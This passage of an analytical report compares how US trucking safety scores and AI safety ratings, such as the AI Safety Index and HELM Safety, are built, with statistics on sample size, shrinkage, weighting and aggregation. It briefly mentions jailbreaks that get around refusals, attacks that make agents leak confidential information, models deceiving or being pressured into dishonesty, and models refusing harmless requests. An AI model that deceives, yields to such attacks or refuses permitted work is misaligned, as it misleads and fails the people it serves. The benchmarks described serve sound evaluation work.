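HELM Safety, from the same Stanford centre as the transparency index, works this way. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in *HELM Safety*, with results for 24 models. It covers violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Another Stanford group, AIMS, has published the scores for individual answers from 81 models, with a page on each of the benchmark's five tests: *HarmBench*, *SimpleSafetyTests*, *BBQ*, *Anthropic Red Team* and *XSTest*.

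In four of the tests, two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, judge each answer from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the answer's score is the average of their ratings. BBQ, which tests for social prejudice, needs no judge because it is multiple choice. It asks each question twice. A question might describe an old man and a young man in a phone shop and ask which of them needed help. The text gives the answer only the second time, so the correct choice the first time is that nobody can tell.

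The table uses scores from the AI Safety Index to show how the answers of xAI's Grok 4.3 lead to its composite score. The points are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

| Test | Prompts | Number of prompts | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, such as for help with cybercrime | 400 | 364 | 0.91 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Blunt requests involving self-harm, violence or crime | 100 | 98 | 0.98 |
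| BBQ | Questions about people from different social groups | 999 | 629 | 0.63 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers | 995 | 886 | 0.89 |
| XSTest | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, mixed with dangerous ones | 450 | 432 | 0.96 |

Composite = (0.91 + 0.98 + 0.63 + 0.89 + 0.96) ÷ 5 = 0.87

Each test counts for a fifth of the composite regardless of its length, so one answer in SimpleSafetyTests affects the composite ten times as much as one answer in BBQ. If every answer counted equally, Grok's score would be 2,409 ÷ 2,944 = 0.82.

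A test can also change when it becomes part of a composite score. The original HarmBench makes its harmful requests using 16 kinds of jailbreak, which are attacks designed to get around a model's refusals. According to Stanford AIMS, HELM Safety leaves out the jailbreaks and makes each request directly. Direct requests are presumably much easier for a model to refuse. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless described HELM Safety's version of HarmBench to its reviewers as a measure of jailbreak resistance.

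Marking errors can matter even more. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ, where each question has three options and random guessing would score about 0.33. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored 0.96 in results that the Future of Life Institute (2025) used in the previous edition. Most likely, the program that marks BBQ didn't recognise the format of the new model's answers. Gemini's composite in the Index is 0.87, which leaves out BBQ. Including BBQ would have lowered it to 0.70.

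Mistral's model scored 0.14 on BBQ, which is also worse than guessing and may have the same cause, but its composite includes BBQ. Without it, Mistral's composite would rise from 0.67 to about 0.81, level with Z.ai's. The reviewers therefore received the two companies' scores side by side, even though similarly suspicious results had been treated differently.

### Other benchmarks and their results

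AIR-Bench takes its list of dangers from government regulations and companies' policies. It has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories, ranging from cyberattacks to defamation, and the score is the share of prompts the model appropriately refuses. Every prompt asks for something a model should refuse, so a model that refused all requests, including harmless ones, would get full marks. HELM Safety guards against this by including XSTest, where models lose points for unnecessary refusals.

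TrustLLM covers six qualities: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. It draws on more than 30 datasets.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, reports a grade instead of an average in its AILuminate benchmark. The benchmark tests models on prompts from 12 hazard categories and gives each model one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, mostly by comparing its rate of unsafe answers with that of reference models. A model that does about as well as the reference gets a Good. Like a carrier's percentile, the grade depends partly on how others perform, but a fixed reference stays the same while the tested models improve.

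The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, publishes a dashboard of six tests, which it chose partly because models don't automatically do better on them as they become more capable. Lower scores are better on all six:

- Agent Red Teaming measures how easily attackers can make an AI agent misbehave, for example by revealing confidential information.
- The Virology Capabilities Test includes expert-level questions that could help someone make a dangerous virus. The score appears to be the share of these that the model answers instead of refusing.
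- Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult academic questions. The dashboard uses it to measure the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right.
- MASK measures how often a model can be pressured into contradicting its own beliefs.
- Machiavelli measures deception in 30 text-based games.
- TextQuests measures needless harm in text adventures.

The composite is a plain average of six test scores, where lower is better. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, it is (44.5 + 42.3 + 28.1 + 17.1 + 56.0 + 20.8) ÷ 6 = 34.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second with 42.3, although it beat Claude on three of the six tests. Nearly all of the gap comes from virology, where Claude scored 42.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 84.0. A government worried about bioterrorism might care about little besides that difference, which a buyer who wants an assistant for office work might reasonably ignore.

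The next table gives the average scores that the reviewers of the AI Safety Index saw, all from May 2026.

| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
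| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba Cloud) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Meta is missing because none of the four had results for its flagship model, Muse Spark. Meta's D− in Current Harms is therefore based on the other indicators.

Three different models come first on the four benchmarks. Qwen leads HELM Safety, GLM leads AIR-Bench, and Claude leads the other two. Mistral comes last on all four, though its result on HELM Safety may be partly due to a marking error. GLM varies the most, from first on AIR-Bench to one of the lower scores on HELM Safety. It scores only 0.46 on XSTest, which would fit a model that refuses too much. But it also has the lowest score of the eight on SimpleSafetyTests, 0.81, which excessive caution wouldn't explain.

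Some of the scores are inconsistent or not directly comparable. Gemini's AIR-Bench average is 0.77, but its scores in the benchmark's four areas range from 0.81 to 0.85. An average cannot be lower than all of its components, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. Qwen's Center for AI Safety average covers only five tests because it has no result for Agent Red Teaming, on which most of the other models did badly. Lower scores are better on this index, and Qwen appears slightly ahead of Gemini, 56.3 to 57.7. On the five tests that both models took, however, Gemini is slightly ahead, with 55.6.

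### The three scores side by side

The last table sets out the parts of a carrier's score next to those of one developer rating and one model benchmark.

| | Safety Measurement System | AI Safety Index | HELM Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | A truck or bus company | An AI developer | One version of a model |
| How many | About 200,000 | 9 | 81 |
| Raw material | Roadside violations and crashes | Documents, survey answers, press reports, benchmark results | Answers to about 2,900 prompts |
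| Who judges | Inspectors, against written regulations | Seven experts, against short descriptions of each grade | Two language models, plus an answer key for BBQ |
| Exposure | Inspections, or vehicles adjusted for mileage | None | Number of prompts, which doesn't reflect how people use the model |
| Minimum data | 1 to 5 inspections with violations, or 2 crashes | No fixed minimum | A full set of answers, though the Index used a composite with one test missing |
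| Weights | Published points for severity and recency | Each reviewer's choice within a domain; domains count equally | The five tests count equally |
| Combination | Points divided by exposure, then ranked | Mean over reviewers, then over domains | Mean over answers, then over tests |
| Standard | Relative to carriers with similar amounts of data | Absolute | Absolute |
| Period | Past 24 months | Evidence available by June 3, 2026 | The day of the test |
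| Result | Up to seven percentiles, with no overall score | Six domain grades and an overall grade | Five test scores and an average |

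## Too few observations, unevenly collected

An inspector stops only some of a carrier's trucks on some days, and a benchmark includes only some of the requests people could make of a model. A different sample would have produced a somewhat different score. The *standard error* measures this variation and is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true value.

If a carrier's true violation rate is *p*, the rate measured from *n* randomly chosen inspections has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). If its trucks would fail 20% of all possible inspections, the standard error after five inspections is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 5) = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. It is 13 points after ten inspections, 9 after 20 and 4 after 100.

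An error of 18 points is almost as large as the 20% rate itself, so the measured rate carries very little information. About a third of such carriers would pass all five inspections and look perfect, while about a quarter would fail at least two and look at least twice as bad as they are. In a ranking of all carriers by raw rate, small carriers will therefore be overrepresented at both ends, even if they are no safer or more dangerous than large ones.

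### Shrinkage

Statisticians often deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average of the group and pulls hardest where there is least data. GAO used a standard version, called empirical Bayes, to estimate carriers' crash rates. It works equally well for violations:

estimated rate = (α + *v*) ÷ (β + *t*)

Here *v* is the carrier's number of violations and *t* is its exposure, such as its number of inspections. GAO estimated α and β from the records of all its carriers. In effect, every carrier starts with β imaginary inspections that found α violations, and its real record is added to them. If carriers differ little, β is large and the estimates shrink strongly toward the group average.

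Suppose α is 2 and β is 10, so the average carrier has 0.2 violations per inspection. A small carrier has had three violations in five inspections, a raw rate of 0.60. Its shrunken rate is (2 + 3) ÷ (10 + 5) = 0.33. A larger carrier has had 18 violations in 40 inspections. Its raw rate is 0.45 and its shrunken rate is (2 + 18) ÷ (10 + 40) = 0.40. Shrinkage reverses the ranking, so the larger carrier now looks worse. This ranking seems more likely to be right, because the larger carrier's bad record covers 40 inspections.

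Shrinkage adds no information about the small carrier. Under the same assumptions, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. The method also bases a small company's estimate partly on how other companies have performed, which an owner with a spotless record might resent. But five clean inspections don't justify an estimate of zero, and GAO considered a true crash rate of zero implausible for any active carrier.

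### GAO's test of the trucking scores

To find out how much small samples affect the SMS, GAO studied 314,757 US-based carriers. Each had at least one inspection or crash between December 2007 and December 2009, and had vehicles both in that period and in the following 18 months. GAO scored the carriers with FMCSA's method, using data from the first period, and then counted about 120,000 crashes among them in the second. It also varied parts of the method, such as the time weights and the minimum amount of data, to see how the results changed.

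The design leaves out carriers that closed before the second period, and some of them may have been among the least safe.

GAO found that most carriers were too small to score precisely. About two-thirds had fewer than four vehicles, and more than 93% had fewer than 20. Many of these vehicles were rarely inspected. GAO noted that one extra violation could raise the violation rate of a carrier with five inspections 20 times as much as that of a carrier with 100 inspections.

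Estimates generally stabilized at around 10 to 20 observations, but the SMS gives some percentiles after three inspections with violations, or even one. The precision a score needs depends on its use, so GAO didn't treat 20 as a strict cutoff. It noted that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention withholds or qualifies health statistics below a threshold of about 16.

The problem was worst in the Unsafe Driving category. Among carriers scored there, those with fewer than 20 vehicles were more than three times as likely as larger ones to exceed the intervention threshold. Nearly all scored carriers with one vehicle exceeded it.

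This happens because the formula divides a company's points by its exposure. The hypothetical freight company in the worked example had 43 points and an exposure of 4.6, so its measure was 9.35. With the same three violations, and assuming a utilization factor of 1, a company with one truck would have a measure of 43 and a company with 20 trucks would have a measure of 2.15. FMCSA would rank all three companies in the same group because each has had three inspections with violations, and the one-truck company would almost certainly end up near the top.

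FMCSA told GAO that it expected this result. A one-truck company gets a score only after three inspections with violations, and FMCSA argued that reaching three with so little time on the road shows a pattern of risky behaviour. That is reasonable, but luck can also produce such a pattern. Imagine 100,000 one-truck companies that all drive equally well and average 0.5 inspections with an Unsafe Driving violation every two years. By chance alone, about 1,400 of them would have three or more in two years. FMCSA would score only these 1,400 and would probably flag nearly all of them.

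GAO also described a one-truck company with two such inspections, which has too little data for a percentile. One more violation, however minor, would probably take it from having no percentile to being above the threshold. Getting back below would then be very hard.

GAO tried an illustrative, stricter rule that required at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles, depending on the category. The number of carriers with at least one score fell from about 89,000 to 44,000. A larger share of the carriers marked as high risk under this rule later had crashes, but many small carriers were left without any score.

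### FMCSA's reply

FMCSA's *Limitations and Uses of Safety Measurement System Data* (2015) objected mainly to this loss of coverage. FMCSA said that 90% of carriers would not meet GAO's standard, so the agency would have to concentrate on the largest companies, which have lower crash rates as a group. In its example, inspectors had caught a carrier's drivers texting in eight out of ten inspections. FMCSA would have to wait for ten more inspections before acting, while a carrier with a few speeding violations in 20 inspections would already be on its list.

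The 90% is less dramatic given that about 62% of carriers already have too little data under the existing rule. The example is also slightly wrong about GAO's alternative, because texting counts as Unsafe Driving, for which GAO required 20 vehicles, not 20 inspections. Correcting this strengthens FMCSA's objection, since a company with five trucks would never have qualified, however often inspectors caught its drivers texting.

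Eight violations in ten inspections are strong evidence. If typical carriers had violations in 20% of inspections, only about one in 13,000 would do this badly by chance. A fixed minimum number of inspections can exclude this evidence, whereas shrinkage still uses it. With the α and β used earlier, the texting carrier's estimated rate would be (2 + 8) ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.50, two and a half times the average. FMCSA's example is therefore a good argument against a high minimum, but not against correcting for small samples.

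FMCSA also disputed that small carriers were being singled out. In its own test, 12% of all carriers with five or fewer vehicles had an alert, compared with 49% of those with more than 500. This is compatible with GAO's finding because FMCSA counted all small carriers, while GAO counted only those with scores. Few small carriers have enough violations to get a score, but those that do nearly always exceed the Unsafe Driving threshold.

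Finally, FMCSA argued that waiting for more data wouldn't identify riskier carriers. Over 18 months, the carriers it flagged under the existing minimum number of inspections had 4.75 crashes per 100 vehicles. The rate was 4.80 with a minimum of ten inspections and 4.76 with a minimum of 20. But these three groups overlap heavily, since each includes all the carriers in the next. When FMCSA separated the carriers by number of inspections, those flagged on ten or fewer had a rate of 4.24, compared with 5.20 for those with 11 to 20. The national average was 3.43.

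So alerts based on little data do appear to contain some information about carriers as a group. FMCSA said that this was all it wanted, and that the SMS was never meant to predict an individual carrier's crash rate. That defence is fairly convincing for screening, but it doesn't justify choosing between two small carriers by their percentiles.

### Inspectors don't sample at random

More data reduces random error but not bias. Inspectors don't choose trucks at random, although the formula for the standard error assumes they do. The National Academies found that inspectors had checked only about 61% of active carriers between late 2013 and late 2015.

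Where a carrier operates also matters. Studies cited by GAO found that officers in some states record certain violations more often than officers elsewhere. States can change their policies quickly, too. North Carolina carried out nearly 16,000 more inspections in 2017 than in the year before, according to the trade magazine Overdrive.

Extra inspections affect the BASICs differently. In Vehicle Maintenance, they also increase exposure, so they do little to raise the measure of a carrier with well-kept trucks. In Unsafe Driving, the exposure is fleet size, which doesn't change with the number of police stops. If two identical fleets operate in different states and police in one state catch speeding drivers twice as often, the fleet in that state will have a measure about twice as high.

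FMCSA notes that some inspections follow a traffic stop for a driving offence. The officer may then examine the truck as well, so bad driving can expose maintenance faults that would have gone unnoticed if the truck had not been stopped. GAO also reported that FMCSA uses SMS scores to tell roadside inspectors about each carrier's problem areas. If inspectors then look harder for those problems, they may record more violations, which would help keep a high score high.

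A violation's weight also depends on which rule the inspector cites. The National Academies gave the example of a truck that slides off a winter road because its driver was going too fast for the conditions. The violation can have a severity weight of 0, 1 or 5. A driver without a medical card can count for 8 points or 1 against the carrier. A large fleet's scores average over many inspectors, but a small carrier's percentile can depend on which inspector it met.

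Other records never reach the database or can't be matched to a carrier. The panel cited evidence that inspectors often fail to report clean inspections. In the Vehicle Maintenance example, one clean inspection lowered the company's measure from 3.42 to 2.95, but the company would have got no credit if the inspector hadn't filed it. Older research found that the federal crash file was missing 15% to 30% of crashes, depending on the state. In the data the panel used, about 24% of the crash records from the previous two years had no carrier number, so FMCSA couldn't attribute them to a carrier.

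Mileage is the weakest part of the exposure data, partly because carriers report it themselves. GAO found that more than half of the carriers in its data hadn't reported any. The National Academies found that by late 2015 only 7.8% of carriers had reported no mileage and another 5.1% had reported zero, although many of the other figures were out of date. The panel noted that a 10% error in a carrier's exposure causes an error of about 10% in its measure, and that carriers may therefore have an incentive to report false figures.

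The figures may now be getting older again. FMCSA launched a new registration system, Motus, in May 2026 and has had trouble keeping it stable. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026), the agency has stopped penalising carriers for failing to update their details every two years, if the update was due on or after June 1, and hasn't said when it will start again. A carrier that has bought trucks since its last update will have too little exposure on file and look worse than it should, while one that has sold trucks will look better than it should.

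Carriers can at least challenge mistakes. FleetOwner's *FMCSA's DataQs revisions now implemented nationwide* (2026) reported that all 50 states now follow the same rules for handling these challenges. States must finish a first review within 21 days and a final one within 45, and explain any refusal in detail. This should remove some false records, but probably unevenly, because carriers have reason to contest violations that didn't happen but not to report ones that inspectors missed, and large companies can more easily spare staff for the paperwork.

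### Many prompts, few graders

Sample size is much less of a problem for AI benchmarks, because anyone with access to a model can send it thousands of prompts. Grok 4.3's composite score of 0.87 on HELM Safety has a standard error of only about 0.006, if each of the benchmark's 2,944 prompts counts as a separate random draw. Even so, a difference of 0.01 between two models measured this precisely could easily be due to chance.

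AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories, or about 18 per category. For a model that scores 0.77, the standard error is about 0.006 if the prompts are independent. The true error is probably larger, because prompts on the same subject resemble each other. If a model handled every prompt in a category the same way, the benchmark would in effect have only 314 prompts, and the standard error would be 0.024.

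Nobody can increase the number of developers in the same way. GAO could compare scores with crashes for about 89,000 carriers, but the AI Safety Index covers only nine companies. With so few, a correlation between its scores and a later outcome would be statistically significant only if it were stronger than about 0.67. Shrinkage also requires an estimate of how widely AI developers differ, and nine companies are too few to estimate that well.

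The number of graders is small too, at seven or fewer per domain. The Future of Life Institute doesn't publish a standard error, but a rough one follows from a few assumptions:

- Five reviewers grade each company in each domain.
- Their grades for the same company have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, about the distance between a B− and a C.
- All their errors are independent.

The standard error of one domain score is then 0.7 ÷ √5 = 0.31. Averaging six domains into a company's overall score reduces it to 0.31 ÷ √6 = 0.13. The gap between two companies' overall scores includes the errors of both, so its standard error is 0.13 × √2 = 0.18.

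The table compares this with the gaps between neighbouring companies in the Summer 2026 edition. The last column gives the chance that a second, equally good panel would reverse each pair's order, if the errors follow a bell curve and nothing else is known about the companies.

| Neighbours | Gap | Gap in standard errors | Chance that a second panel reverses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.38 | 2.1 | 7% |
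| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0.27 | 1.5 | 15% |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | 0.69 | 3.8 | Under 1% |
| Meta and Z.ai | 0.44 | 2.4 | 4% |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | 0.01 | 0.1 | 48% |
| Alibaba Cloud and xAI | 0.22 | 1.2 | 19% |
| xAI and DeepSeek | 0.18 | 1.0 | 24% |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | 0.14 | 0.8 | 29% |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI is probably real. OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind is more doubtful, and the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is about as likely to be wrong as right.

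The result depends heavily on the assumed spread. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of a gap would be 0.10, and OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind would look reliable. With a standard deviation of 1.0, it would be 0.26, and even Anthropic's lead would be uncertain. The spread is probably smaller at the bottom of the list, because there is no spread when every reviewer gives a company an F, so the last few gaps may be more reliable than the table suggests.

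The institute could settle this by publishing the standard deviation of the grades in each domain. It keeps individual grades confidential, presumably so that reviewers can be frank, but the standard deviation wouldn't reveal who gave which grade. GAO similarly criticised FMCSA for publishing scores without any measure of their precision.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Independence is the least realistic of the three assumptions, and the effect of dropping it depends on what the errors have in common.

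Some reviewers are stricter than others. This hardly affects the gap between two companies, because a strict reviewer who grades both lowers both scores. If differences in strictness account for half of the variance in grades, the standard error of a gap falls from 0.18 to 0.13. Strictness matters more for comparisons over time. The panel for the Summer 2026 edition included one new member. If a new reviewer grades a full point lower than the person they replaced, a domain score based on five reviewers falls by 0.2, even if the company hasn't changed.

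A reviewer's general opinion of a company can also influence their grades in every domain. Someone who distrusts xAI because of images people made with Grok might grade its governance more harshly too. Errors in the six domains are then less likely to cancel out. If the same five reviewers grade every domain, and each reviewer's errors about a company correlate at 0.3 between domains, the standard error of a gap rises to 0.29. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would then be only 1.3 standard errors.

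A bias that the whole panel shares is harder to detect. All the reviewers read the same file, and they may have read the same news stories and know the same people. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". If they all rated Anthropic 0.2 points too high because it documents its work well, its true lead over OpenAI would be 0.18 points, not 0.38. Adding reviewers with similar backgrounds wouldn't help, and a second panel with the same file would probably repeat the mistake. The percentages in the table cover only disagreement between panels, so they don't include this kind of error.

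### Zero incidents

Serious incidents would be more direct evidence than experts' opinions, but they are rare, and many companies will have none on record. The *rule of three* estimates how high the true incident rate could still be in that case. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent trials, the rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. This is because, if the rate is *p*, the chance of no incidents is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *p* is 3 ÷ *n* and is even lower at higher rates.

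A crash-free record is very weak evidence that a small trucking company is safe. A company that runs four trucks for two years without a crash has eight truck-years of experience, so its true crash rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 8, or 0.375 crashes per truck per year. That is about 16 times the national average implied by FMCSA's figures. The company would need about 130 truck-years without a crash to show that it was no worse than average.

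A model that passes all 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests could still fail 3% of similar prompts. A company that checks a random million conversations and finds no serious harm has much stronger evidence, since the rate of serious harm is probably below three in a million. But if it handles a billion conversations, up to 3,000 could still be seriously harmful.

Two companies with no known incidents can therefore have very different amounts of evidence for their safety. If one has served ten million people and the other ten thousand, the upper limit on the incident rate is a thousand times higher for the second. The Index has no measure of exposure that would distinguish them.

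One catastrophe could affect everyone, so the relevant trials are closer to years than to conversations. After four years without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.75 catastrophes a year. Nobody believes the risk is that high, so reviewers learn almost nothing from the clean record and have to judge the companies' plans and precautions instead.

The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed an incident. If only one in ten becomes public, the limit is ten times higher, at 30 ÷ *n*. The same assumption matters to the reviewers' disagreement about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where the lack of reported retaliation is reassuring only if employees who suffered it could have told the public.

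### Disclosure takes the place of inspection

Outsiders learn about most safety practices at AI companies only when the companies describe them. Disclosure is therefore the nearest equivalent to a roadside truck inspection, except that the AI company decides what to show.

Five of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 edition answered the institute's survey, and those five took the top five places. They averaged 1.83 points, compared with 0.58 for the four that didn't answer. If answering had nothing to do with a company's score, the chance of this split would be one in 126.

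There are at least two possible explanations. Careful companies may be more willing to answer because they have more to report. Not answering may also lower a company's grade, both because answering is one of the Index's indicators and because reviewers have less to give credit for. Probably both are true, but we can't tell from the published grades how much each contributes. xAI, for example, failed to submit the survey for the first time since the first edition, and its grade fell from D to F in that edition. But it also faced serious complaints about Grok, so the missing survey may explain only a small part of the fall.

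The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, and this could affect the ranking. If xAI's governance, which got an F, would deserve a C with everything visible to reviewers, its overall score would rise by up to 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33, to 0.98, and it would move from seventh place to fifth. There's no particular reason to think that xAI has good governance that it keeps secret, but the calculation suggests that missing evidence in one domain can change a score by more than most of the gaps between companies in the lower half of the list.

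The SMS and the Index treat missing data in opposite ways. FMCSA gives no percentile to a carrier with too little data, so a lack of evidence can't hurt the carrier. The Index grades companies even if they stay silent, so they can't avoid a bad grade by withholding information. But a low grade can then reflect either known failings or a lack of evidence. A separate mark for how much evidence the reviewers had would help readers tell the difference.

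Answering more questions doesn't remove the bias either, because companies can choose to report their strengths. Unreported failures make AI companies look better than they are, the opposite of the effect that unreported clean inspections have on carriers. Investigative journalists correct this to some extent, and the institute used their work to document practices that companies hadn't disclosed. But journalists' attention is probably uneven, as that of state police forces is. A famous American company is likely to attract more reporters than a less familiar one, and so to have more of its failings on record.

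Some important practices are very hard to observe from outside. The institute couldn't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. It chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies. This makes sense for a public scorecard, but the overall grade therefore leaves out a precaution that could matter a great deal if someone tried to steal a dangerous model.

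## How weights, averages and grade boundaries decide the order

Even perfect evidence about every company wouldn't settle their order, because the order also depends on how a score's developers combine that evidence. The OECD handbook divides this work into steps, in which developers put the indicators on a common scale (normalisation), give each one a weight, and choose a formula that turns the weighted values into a single number. Each step can change the ranking even if nothing about the companies changes.

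### Putting indicators on one scale

A popular way to normalise is the min-max method:

normalised value = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

One scaling method gives the worst performer 0, the best 1, and everyone else a score in between. Another expresses each value as the number of standard deviations above or below the mean. A third keeps only the ranks and discards the distances between values.

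The choice can matter even for indicators that already look comparable. Suppose a buyer is comparing Z.ai's GLM 5.1 with xAI's Grok 4.3 and wants to combine the four benchmark averages that the reviewers of the AI Safety Index saw. The buyer first reverses the Center for AI Safety's score so that higher is better on all four.

| Method | GLM 5.1 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.696 | 0.685 |
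| Average after min-max | 0.637 | 0.639 |
| The same, with Mistral's HELM Safety score corrected to 0.81 | 0.538 | 0.575 |

GLM ranks first on the plain average, but Grok ranks first, very narrowly, after min-max scaling. The eight models' scores range from 0.50 to 0.62 on TrustLLM and from 0.40 to 0.94 on AIR-Bench. Min-max scaling stretches both ranges to the same length, so a difference of 0.01 on TrustLLM counts 4.5 times as much as the same difference on AIR-Bench.

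The last row leaves out a third company's result, Mistral's suspicious BBQ score. DeepSeek's 0.80 then becomes the bottom of the HELM Safety scale, which increases Grok's lead over GLM from almost nothing to 0.04. The handbook warns that extreme values can distort min-max scores in this way.

The Index's letter grades avoid the problem because they refer to absolute standards. But the conversion from letters to numbers is also a choice. Neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, except for D− and F, which are worth 0.7 and 0. A reviewer's choice between a D− and an F therefore affects the score about twice as much as a choice between a B and a B−. This matters a lot at the bottom of the list, where half of the lower six companies' domain grades are Fs.

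### Choosing the weights

The handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them. That includes equal weights, which most composites use. The Index weights its six domains equally. If reviewers also weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four in Safety Frameworks would count for 1/24 of the overall score and each of the ten in Information Sharing for 1/60. Whistleblowing, the subject of three of the four governance indicators, would then make up an eighth of the score, three times as much as a company's plan for surviving the arrival of superhuman AI.

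The handbook tests how much weights matter by recalculating the Technology Achievement Index for 23 countries with several sets of weights. The index ranks countries on eight indicators, such as patents, schooling and internet use. Some sets of weights came from statistical analysis of the data, and others came from experts, who either divided 100 points among the indicators or compared the indicators two at a time.

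Finland came first or joint first with every method. South Korea was fifth with equal weights but second with weights from paired comparisons, which gave more weight to technology exports and university enrolment. Norway was 12th with equal weights, 16th with the paired comparisons and fifth with a "benefit of the doubt" method, which scores each country using the weights that suit it best. Norway's rank therefore depends mostly on the method, while Finland's is fairly secure.

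Nobody can repeat this test on the AI Safety Index's indicators, because they have no separate scores or fixed weights. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) acknowledges a tension between letting reviewers emphasise what they find important and keeping the panel consistent. For instance, military use of AI was one of the nine indicators in Current Harms. The institute says reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, although it describes xAI and Mistral as actively pursuing defence partnerships too. If so, the indicator had a different weight for different companies.

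### When strength in one domain pays for failure in another

An arithmetic mean lets a high score make up for a low one. The OECD handbook gives the example of two countries scored on four indicators. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other 6 on all four. Both average 6, though life in them would be very different.

The Index works the same way. Anthropic's lowest grade is a D+ in Existential Safety. If every reviewer had given it an F there, its overall score would have fallen by at most 0.28 (1.7 ÷ 6), from 2.66 to 2.38. Anthropic would still have had a C+ and come first.

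A geometric mean makes such failures more expensive. It multiplies the scores and takes a root:

geometric mean = (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

With a geometric mean, the handbook's uneven country drops to 2.14, while the even one stays at 6. A geometric mean also gives companies more reason to improve their weakest areas. Anthropic's letter grades, converted to numbers, have a geometric mean of 2.45. Raising its Existential Safety grade from D+ to C would add 0.18, but an equally large improvement in Information Sharing, from B+ to A, would add only 0.08. With an arithmetic mean, either improvement would add 0.12, so a company might as well pick the easier one, which is probably publishing more documents.

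However, the geometric mean can heavily penalize a single low score. When the handbook applied it to the technology index, South Korea fell from fifth place to 16th because its internet indicator was only 4.8, compared with Finland's 200.2, and its strong patent score couldn't make up the difference. The method also requires values above zero. Each of the lower six companies in the AI Safety Index has an F in at least one domain, so all six would score 0 and tie for last place. Adding a point to every grade before multiplying would separate them again, but the size of that addition would be another arbitrary choice.

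A simpler option is a floor, such as capping the overall grade at one full letter above the company's worst domain. On letter values, Anthropic's D+ in Existential Safety would limit it to 2.3, and its lead over OpenAI would shrink from 0.38 to 0.02. This would suit readers who think no amount of transparency makes up for having no way to control a dangerous system. But the final order would depend heavily on a single domain, graded by a few people, and the rule would ignore most of what they found in the other five.

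FMCSA's truck scores use a type of floor. Violations within one BASIC add up, but a good percentile in one BASIC can't cancel a bad one in another, and a single percentile above the threshold is enough for an alert. The "high risk" label depended on the number of high percentiles. According to GAO's 2014 audit, a carrier received the label at that time if it exceeded the thresholds in any four BASICs, or if it scored 85 or more in Unsafe Driving, Hours-of-Service Compliance or the Crash Indicator and also exceeded the threshold in one other BASIC.

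Counting wins can produce a different order from averaging. The handbook describes a method, based on the work of the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet, that compares two countries by the number of indicators on which each does better and ignores the margins. Applied to the letter grades in each domain, it ranks xAI above Z.ai. xAI has the better grade in Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks, Z.ai has the better grade in Current Harms, and they tie in the other three. The average favours Z.ai because it leads by 1.7 points in its one domain, while xAI leads by 0.7 and 0.3 in its two. Which method is better depends on whether a big lead in one domain should be able to offset small deficits elsewhere. The handbook recommends counting if weights are supposed to express importance, because in an average they determine how much of a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another.

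### Which pairs survive other weights

The handbook recommends testing all these choices together. In an *uncertainty analysis*, a computer picks a normalisation method, a set of weights and a formula at random, calculates the ranking, and repeats this many times. This gives a range of plausible ranks for each country. A *sensitivity analysis* then estimates how much of the variation in ranks comes from each choice.

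A small sensitivity test of the AI Safety Index needs only the published letter grades for each domain. It varies the six domain weights, treating every combination that adds up to 100% as equally likely, and still combines the grades with an arithmetic mean.

| Higher-ranked company | Lower-ranked company | Where the lower-ranked company has the better letter | Share of weightings that reverse them |
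|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Nowhere | 0% |
| OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Nowhere | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | Meta | Nowhere | 0% |
| Meta | Z.ai | Current Harms | 7% |
| Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | Governance | 100% |
| Z.ai | xAI | Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks | 40% |
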